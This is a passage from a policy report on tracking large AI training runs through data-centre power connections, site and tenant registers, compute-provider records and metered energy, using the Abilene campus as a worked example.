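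Much of this capacity does not exist yet. In March 2025 Crusoe had a little over 1.6 gigawatts in operation or under construction. NERC expected US data centres to have about 79.5 gigawatts of load by the end of 2027. Crusoe's contracts equal about 6 per cent of that, though some of the buildings will probably open after 2027.

Neither the chip owner nor the AI developer built the eight buildings for Oracle and OpenAI at Abilene. Once they are all running, these buildings will have an estimated IT power of 824 MW, or roughly 5 per cent of the 15.1 GW in one version of Epoch AI's dataset.

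These figures cannot be scaled up to the whole market because companies such as Google and Meta also build their own sites. A site register could supply the missing figure if it listed the building's owner, the chips' owner and the main user separately.

### Why the tenant can change without a new application

Planning permission covers land and buildings, air permits cover generators and turbines, and connection agreements cover electrical equipment. All of these can stay the same when one tenant replaces another.

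The intended user of the Abilene expansion changed before the buildings existed. Oracle and OpenAI had considered adding more capacity beside their eight buildings, but Microsoft took over the project in March 2026. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind* cites a Bloomberg report that financing talks had stalled and OpenAI's needs had changed. Oracle disputed claims of delays at the site.

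Crusoe (2026) describes the new campus as a 900 MW site with its own power plant and two buildings, each with 336 MW of IT power. Workers were already clearing land when Crusoe announced Microsoft as the customer. Together, the neighbouring campuses will have 2.1 GW for two competing AI companies. An analyst who attributed all of it to OpenAI would overestimate the company's share by about 75 per cent.

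A grid operator would have little reason to restudy a project just because its tenant changed, since one company's AI servers are likely to behave much like another's. A project can even switch industries and keep the same location. The Abilene site was first planned as a cryptocurrency mine, and its developers redesigned and enlarged it after ChatGPT's success.

Texas requires a form when a permit changes hands, as one did at Longhorn Data Center. The new owner has to confirm that the type of pollutants will not change and the amount will not rise. The form has no question about who uses the computers. If Oracle rented its chips to a new customer, the permit holder would stay the same, so there would be no transfer to report.

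Some projects begin before they have a definite user. Crusoe and the energy company Tallgrass were developing a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Cheyenne, Wyoming, for a tenant they had not named. Crusoe paused construction in June 2026. According to ServerNews, the customer requested the pause, but Collins (2026) reports in TechRadar's *Crusoe said it had "paused" a plan* that it came after Crusoe had failed to win customers, including Google. If Collins is right, an official who had asked for the user's name at the application stage could have received only a guess.

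Companies may become more open at the planning stage. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements for its data-centre projects, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft получит 700 МВт в ИИ ЦОД Crusoe*. Local officials should then be able to name Microsoft earlier. The promise does not apply to other developers or to the customers who later rent Microsoft's machines.

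### What NERC and the EU require operators to know

NERC's first draft, in April 2026, might have brought large tenants onto its register. It defined a "Computational Load Entity" as an end user, or an entity that "hosts end users", that receives electric power for computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). To qualify, the entity had to contribute to a total connected load above the threshold and host at least 1 MW of computing. NERC (2026) explained that it wanted to exclude large loads with only a trivial amount of computing equipment.

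The wording left unclear who would register in a shared building. A 100 MW site might have 40 tenants of 2.5 MW each. Every tenant is an end user with more than 1 MW of computing and contributes to the total. On a broad reading, NERC could have received 41 registrations, one from the operator and one from each tenant. On a narrower reading, only the operator would have registered, because only the operator receives power from the grid.

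The August draft removes most of this ambiguity. As Ampyx Cyber explains, NERC moved the test into a new definition of the site, so the size and contents of the building determine whether anyone has to register. The 100 MW site would then have at most two registrants, the owner and the operator, or one if the same company does both. This is simpler for grid engineers, who need somebody to call when a site disconnects. But a tenant would not have to register just because it has computers inside.

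At Abilene, Crusoe or a related company would probably have to register. OpenAI, which uses the chips, would not have to unless it also ran the buildings. Oracle's position is less clear, because it runs the computers but perhaps not the site. Brinckman quotes the definition of the owner as the entity that "owns and maintains" the site. In some whole-building leases, the landlord owns the building and the tenant maintains it, so neither exactly fits.

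To supply the modelling data required by the standards that NERC (2026) posted in August, a registered landlord would have to ask its tenants about their power supplies and the expected use or behaviour of their equipment. Landlords may start requiring this information in their leases, but they could supply the data without finding out who rents a tenant's computers.

EU energy reporting comes closer to describing the business arrangement. The delegated regulation of 2024 divides data centres into three types. An enterprise data centre serves the company that runs it. In a colocation data centre, customers install and manage their own equipment. In a co-hosting data centre, customers run their services on equipment that the operator provides. An operator therefore has to know whether its customers bring their own servers, and it may depend on those customers for figures on server capacity.

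The three types describe an operator and its direct customers, which is too simple for a site like Abilene. If the site were in the EU, Crusoe's buildings would probably count as colocation, because Oracle installs its own computers. From OpenAI's side, the arrangement looks more like co-hosting, because Oracle provides the computers. An overseer could learn from either label that someone other than the operator uses the site, but the reports do not include the customer's name.

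| Rule | Who registers or reports | What the operator needs to know about tenants | What it does not have to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC, April 2026 draft | End users and entities that host them | How much computing they have | The purpose of the computing |
| NERC, August 2026 draft | Site owner and site operator | How their equipment behaves electrically, and its expected use or behaviour | A list of tenants or their customers |
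| EU energy reporting | Data-centre operator | Whether they bring their own equipment, and some data about it | Customers' names and the purpose of the computing |

### Asking the compute provider

An overseer could instead go to the company that rents out the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making compute providers intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It compares the idea to existing rules for airlines, which check passengers' identities and sometimes refuse boarding, and for banks, which keep records to prevent money laundering. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and, in some cases, cut off customers who break the rules.

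The proposal relies mainly on information that providers already have, such as whom they bill and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to recognise large-scale training and measure how much computation it uses. Providers can't currently check finer details, such as the training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data.

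If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days, the provider bills for 28.8 million chip-hours. In that time the chips could complete about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, or just over 10²⁶ FLOP at their full speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The provider can therefore put a much tighter upper bound on the computing this customer could have used for training than an analyst who knows only the site's total megawatts.

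The estimate is less reliable when a customer uses several providers. If the same customer rented 5,000 H100s from each of four companies, each company would see 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10²⁵ FLOP, and none could see that the total was four times as large. A reseller can lead to an overestimate instead. The original provider sees one customer with 20,000 chips and might suspect a large training run, when the reseller has divided the chips among 40 unrelated companies.

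The bill also doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model or spent two months answering chatbot questions. A provider could look for signs of training in the chips' built-in readings, as Rahman and Tajdari did. This may be harder when a customer rents whole machines and controls all the software on them, because the provider might be limited to measurements from outside the machines. Heim and colleagues also list resistance to evasion as an unsolved problem.

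The legal basis for the idea has weakened in the United States. Heim and colleagues used Executive Order 14110 as their case study because it called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A colocation landlord knows less about its customers than a cloud provider does. It has the name on the lease, the floor space, the size of the circuits and perhaps the power readings for each hall. Its staff may see crates of servers arrive, but the landlord has no customer accounts that record computing use and no access to the machines. Heim and colleagues define compute providers as firms that make computing resources available for AI, which describes a cloud company better than a business that rents out space and electricity.

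A colocation tenant that trains models on its own chips is in effect its own compute provider. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover such companies, so that an AI developer cannot avoid them by calling its computing internal. But the government would then be relying on the AI developer to report on itself. The proposal works better at Abilene, where Oracle can report on OpenAI, than at Google's data centre in Omaha, where the chip owner and the AI developer may be the same company.

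Where the landlord and the provider are separate companies, an overseer could check one company's records against the other's. If a provider reports 20,000 H100s in use in a hall, the average load should be about 26 MW, including cooling. If the landlord's meter showed 50 MW, the other 24 MW might come from the provider's other customers in the hall or from chips it had failed to report. The landlord would have to meter the hall separately, and the overseer would need access to both sets of records.

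## Proposals to register training runs through these approvals

To compare a compute provider's records with a landlord's, a government has to require both companies to keep records. The United States briefly planned a broader reporting system under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order would have led to a register of computing sites and a register of training runs.

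### The 2023 executive order

The order directed the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing the most capable AI models would describe their training, safety tests and protection of the finished weights. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster would report its location and total computing power. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the threshold for models as more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data.

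The Commerce Department first surveyed companies in January 2024, and responses were mandatory. In September, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) proposed permanent quarterly reports. Companies would report their activities in the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. Commerce would then send detailed questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. Six months' notice of a training run would be far more useful to an overseer than a grid application filed years before the chips arrive.

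Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* gives the threshold for clusters as 10²⁰ operations a second, with network links of at least 300 gigabits a second. That is about 100,000 H100s, or 170 MW at peak power. A slightly smaller cluster could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month without appearing on the list of sites. The developer would still have had to report the run itself, so each threshold covered some cases that the other missed.

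Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act rather than energy or planning law. The act lets the president demand information about whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce argued that military equipment will increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know who can build the models and how reliable they are. The department promised to treat the answers as confidential.

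President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the proposed rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 successor, Executive Order 14409, which expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not license them.

### What developers have to report now

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must also keep technical documentation that states the computation used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. An overseer could compare the energy figure with a meter reading, but would find it hard to identify the right meter because the Act does not require the documentation to state the data centre's location.

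California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest of them must publish their safety policies and report serious safety incidents to the state, but they do not have to list their training runs or sites. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar.

These laws apply to the model or its developer, whereas a Florida law applies to the grid connection, though for a different purpose. According to Compute Law Blog, a Florida public utility may not serve a data centre backed by an entity from certain foreign countries. The law presumes that an investor with at least 25 per cent of a company's votes or profits controls it. The utility has to find out who backs the data centre, but not whether anyone there trains AI models. The test may also miss a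 tenant that rents computers there later. For AI oversight, the law is mainly useful as an example of a legislature making electricity service depend on a condition unrelated to the safety of the network.

The AI Now Institute proposes that FERC maintain a national database of proposed data centres, compiled with state regulators and grid operators, to forecast electricity demand and stop utilities from building too much. The database would be a good starting point for a register of sites, but it would not record training runs.

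### Power monitoring in the international plans

Plans for international agreements would go further by limiting training as well as recording it. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight such plans into three tasks: preventing violations at known sites, keeping new chips out of unknown ones, and finding sites that a country has hidden. The first task falls mostly to inspectors and the second to chip tracking. Power monitoring is used for the third. Five plans include it, all alongside on-site inspectors and a register of chip locations, so none depends on electricity data alone.

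Wasil and colleagues treat energy monitoring as something one country can do without another's permission, either by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using its own devices to measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, they cite researchers who compared China's reported economic growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the official figures were exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state could respond to such monitoring, for example by putting the data centre inside a power plant.

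Scher and Thiergart describe two uses for electricity data. Intelligence agencies could study a country's grid and its off-grid generation for signs of a large site. At a known site, inspectors could use what the paper calls "power accounting", which means calculating how much power the declared chips should draw and comparing it with the actual load. A higher load than expected would suggest undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that this is difficult when a site mixes older and newer hardware. For example, equipment with the computing power of 10,000 H100s needs about 17 MW at peak if the chips are all H100s, but only 11.5 MW if they are as efficient as those at Abilene. An inspector who wrongly assumed the chips were all H100s could overlook another 4,800 H100-equivalents of newer ones.

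In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues would use electricity data to test declarations. Each state would declare its data centres to the other, which would check the list against what it knows about the grid. A large load with no declared site nearby would be a reason to ask questions. Harack and colleagues accept that such data reveal very little about the computing itself.

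Harack and colleagues also explain that a state might refuse to share detailed information about its power grid because it is strategically valuable, and revealing it could make the country less secure. They suggest a secure computer system that would compare this information with the other side's without showing either side the other's data. But the inspecting state could choose its inputs so that the answers revealed where the other's large loads are. The state under inspection might also learn how much foreign intelligence services knew. Harack and colleagues think the technique has potential but needs more study.

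The fourth plan, by Miotti and colleagues, combines power monitoring with licences for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and a ban above 10²⁷, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's tables. The fifth, a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It would also monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. This low limit is meant to make illegal training impractically slow, since a developer with 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Electricity data could help find only much larger clusters.

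Koopmanschap and Barten point out that power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, which a hostile state would not provide. A government can order its own utilities to cooperate, so electricity data should be more useful for domestic regulation than for a treaty. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips internationally, but think that focusing on data centres may be enough where companies have less reason or ability to hide.

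### An illustrative domestic scheme

The scheme below is an illustration, not a published proposal. It has a trigger set in megawatts, a declaration for the site, tenant records, a declaration for the training run, and a check against metered energy.

A law could cover every site with at least 20 MW of power, from the grid or its own generators. The utility could not supply power to a site until an AI regulator confirmed that it had received a declaration. If a site had its own power plant and no grid connection, the air agency would withhold its operating permit instead. At Abilene's ratio of power to computing, a site just under 20 MW would need about five and a half months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the 20 MW threshold would cover any single site that could complete one much faster. It would miss a run divided among many 6 MW sites. It would also miss data centres already operating, unless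 the law set them a deadline to register.

The site declaration would list the owner, the operator, the direct tenants and the number of AI chips of each type they expected to install. The operator would update it every quarter, because chips arrive late and tenants change. The declaration would correct the two main weaknesses of a connection file, which often lists only a project company and omits the number of chips. But the operator could lie or repeat a tenant's lie. An inspector could check the declaration against the chip seller's records or count the chips on site.

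Next, everyone who rents out space or computers at the site would have to identify each customer using more than 1 MW and keep the record for five years. At Abilene, Crusoe would have to identify Oracle as its tenant, and Oracle would have to identify OpenAI as its customer. The regulator could then follow the chain of contracts from the building to the user.

Executive Order 14110 included a narrower rule of this kind for cloud companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75* describes duties to keep records and report on foreign customers and foreign resellers, including those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The legal basis was a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. These duties would not have covered an American developer renting from an American cloud company, so the illustrative scheme also covers domestic customers.

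A tenant could try to stay below the limit by renting through several companies. Twenty companies with 0.9 MW each would together have 18 MW, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six months. Requiring landlords and providers to record the ultimate owner of each customer would make this harder, but would also add paperwork for customers that have nothing to do with AI.

The fourth duty would require the AI developer to declare the planned computation, the dates and all the sites involved before starting a training run that it expected to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and to report the final figures afterwards. The other records don't show what the computing is for, and only the developer can reliably add up the work done at different sites.

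The law would have to define a training run carefully. Otherwise a developer could count the first stage of training and later improvements as separate runs, and keep each below the threshold. The draft treaty counts both stages as training runs and sets a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for later training. Even with a good definition, a developer could deliberately break the rule by not filing.

The regulator has the most leverage before the site has power. The first declaration of a training run might be due two years later, when the utility could enforce the rule only by shutting down a working data centre and all its tenants. A fine on the developer would be more proportionate. The regulator can therefore use the grid approval to obtain the site declaration, but the duty to declare runs would need its own legal basis and penalties.

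### Checking declarations against metered energy

A 50 MW load uses 90 GWh in 75 days. On the earlier assumptions, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s needs the same amount of energy. The table shows what a regulator could conclude if a hall full of H100s had used 90 GWh over those 75 days.

| Declared use of the hall | What the meter reading suggests |
|---|---|
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | The declaration is plausible |
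| A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and nothing else | About 45 GWh went on idle chips, other services or undeclared training |
| Chatbot services only | The hall used enough energy for a run at the threshold, so the provider's records need checking |
| A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Other sites probably did some of the work, or some of the power did not pass through the meter |

The third case is the hardest because a developer that trains a model and declares the energy as chatbot use would have an ordinary meter reading. The regulator would need evidence about the work itself, such as the provider's logs or the faster electrical measurements described earlier.

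Honest operators would also have trouble accounting for all their electricity. *From Chips to Grids*, published by interface, reports that utilisation in clusters with several clients is often 30 to 40 per cent, and that idle equipment still needs power for cooling and networking. Suppose the chips work 35 per cent of the time, and an idle chip and its share of the building's cooling and networking draw a third of the power they draw at full load. Idle time would then account for about 38 per cent of the site's electricity. According to interface, European monitoring covers total electricity use and cooling efficiency but does not measure how intensively the hardware is used. A regulator would need that figure to tell whether unexplained electricity use came from idle chips or undeclared computing.

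The regulator would therefore have to allow a margin of error, and a large training run could fit inside it. If the regulator ignored discrepancies of up to 20 per cent, a 50 MW site running at full power could leave 88 GWh unexplained in a year, almost enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s. Quarterly checks would reduce the margin to about 22 GWh per quarter, but a developer could spread the run over four quarters. At a one-gigawatt site, 20 per cent is 200 MW, enough to complete the run in 19 days.

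Separate meters for each hall would make undeclared training harder to hide. If the gigawatt site had 50 halls of 20 MW, a 20 per cent margin would leave only 4 MW unexplained in each. A developer that wanted 200 MW of undeclared training would have to hide part of it in every hall. This would be very difficult if the halls had different tenants, but a single company occupying the whole site could still do it.

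### Who should report

The illustrative scheme asks several companies for information, but a legislature that wanted a simpler law might choose only one.

An advantage of reporting at the site is that a large building is hard to hide from its own government and cannot run without power. The operator can truthfully report the site's capacity without knowing what its tenants are computing. A register also need not cost much. Collins estimates that FracFocus, the fracking database, costs about $1 million a year to run, though that covers a website that receives reports, and inspections would cost far more.

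A compute provider knows its customers and how many chips each has rented. It has less reason than the developer to conceal a run, since the model is not its own. It can also report customers who never file anything. Only two of the eight plans in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison require providers to check their customers' identities, perhaps because the plans focus on states, which can build their own data centres. The case for using providers is stronger in a country where many AI developers rent their computers, and weakest when one company owns the chips and trains the model.

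Developers have the most accurate information about their own training, since they choose the sites and know when a run begins. Existing laws already require them to track total computation, so another form would add little work. A duty on the developer also still applies if the developer changes provider or moves a run to another country. The drawback is that this approach relies on reports from the company with the most to hide.

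Chip reporting could be the best way to track training spread over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart propose that owners register their chips and where they are located, and that the register be updated after each sale. Few factories make advanced AI chips, so officials could start with the manufacturers' lists. Inspectors would also not have to visit thousands of data centres that have no AI chips.

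A chip register must identify each chip in a way that its owner cannot fake. Harack and colleagues say some chips already contain a secret digital key that could serve this purpose, but its security remains in doubt. Officials could instead mark each chip with adhesive glitter, photograph the pattern and compare it at occasional inspections to check that the right chip was still in place. The register would not show what the chips were computing, and it would omit chips sold before the rule began unless their owners declared them.

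A domestic law would probably work best if it put the main reporting duty on developers and required providers to confirm what their customers report. A site register would help find companies that had reported nothing. Chip tracking would matter more in an agreement between rival states, where a government might itself be hiding a data centre.

### Objections

Grid and planning offices have no legal authority over AI training. *Governing the Energy Bottleneck* (Wiseman and McHale, 2026) describes concerns about large electricity users in terms of other customers' rates and the reliability of service. A utility that refused a connection over a missing AI report would probably lose in court unless a law allowed the refusal. In its section on AI risks to critical infrastructure, Executive Order 14110 only encouraged independent regulatory agencies, including FERC, to consider new rules within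 their own areas of authority (Federal Register, 2023).

This is a good reason not to stretch existing rules, but a legislature could write new ones. Florida's ownership condition shows one way to do this through the utility. The Defense Production Act is another route, since it already lets the US government demand information from companies without involving the grid. The information would still have to serve national defence.

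Planners and utility engineers also lack the expertise to judge a training run, but under the illustrative scheme they would only check that the regulator had issued a receipt. The utility is a better place for this check than the planning authority, because there are fewer utilities than local councils and a by-right project may never have a planning hearing.

Delay is a more serious problem. Wiseman and McHale call grid access a bottleneck, and another form could make it worse. In the Texas audit, the pause that probably made companies answer also delayed their projects. The law could limit the delay by letting the utility proceed if the regulator had not replied within ten working days. The developer or its tenants already know most of the information in a site declaration and could file it during construction. Run declarations would be filed after energisation, so they would not delay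 the connection.

A register would also attract spies and saboteurs. Commerce called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The locations alone would add little to what planning files and satellite images already show. A list that linked each building to its tenants and current training runs would be much more valuable to an attacker.

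The regulator could reduce this risk by leaving tenant records with the operators and asking for them only when other figures disagreed. An operator might then alter the records before handing them over. To prevent this, Harack and colleagues describe a cryptographic commitment, a short code that is calculated from a file but reveals nothing useful about its contents. The operator would send the regulator a new code each quarter. If the operator later changed a record, it would no longer match the code. This would not help if the record had been false from the start.

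Companies might respond to the rules by training models abroad. A site register cannot cover that training, but a reporting duty on the developer can. Commerce's proposed rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", and the EU's AI Act covers models offered in the EU wherever their developers train them. A foreign company that stayed out of both markets would be subject to neither, and only an international agreement or control over chips could constrain it. Filing a report also costs very little compared with moving a large data centre project, so the risk of relocation is a stronger objection to rules that ban or delay training.

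Any fixed threshold will go out of date. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Omaar (2024) criticised Commerce's use of computing thresholds. Commerce had planned to update its thresholds as the technology changed, and the draft treaty describes its numbers as guesses that need further study.

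The regulator would also have to lower the megawatt threshold as chips become more efficient. If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, as assumed earlier, the threshold would have to fall from 20 MW to about 7 MW after three years to cover the same amount of computing. Scher and Thiergart propose registering every data centre above 1 MW, including those without AI chips if their owners could install some later. Koopmanschap and Barten could only narrow the number of data centres of that size worldwide to between about 1,325 and 30,000.

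A lower trigger would be easier to justify if most of these sites' operators had little to do. An operator with no AI chips could say so on a one-page form and file again only if that changed. The regulator could use megawatts only to decide who had to send the first form. Once it knew how many chips the other sites contained, it could base their remaining duties on computing power.
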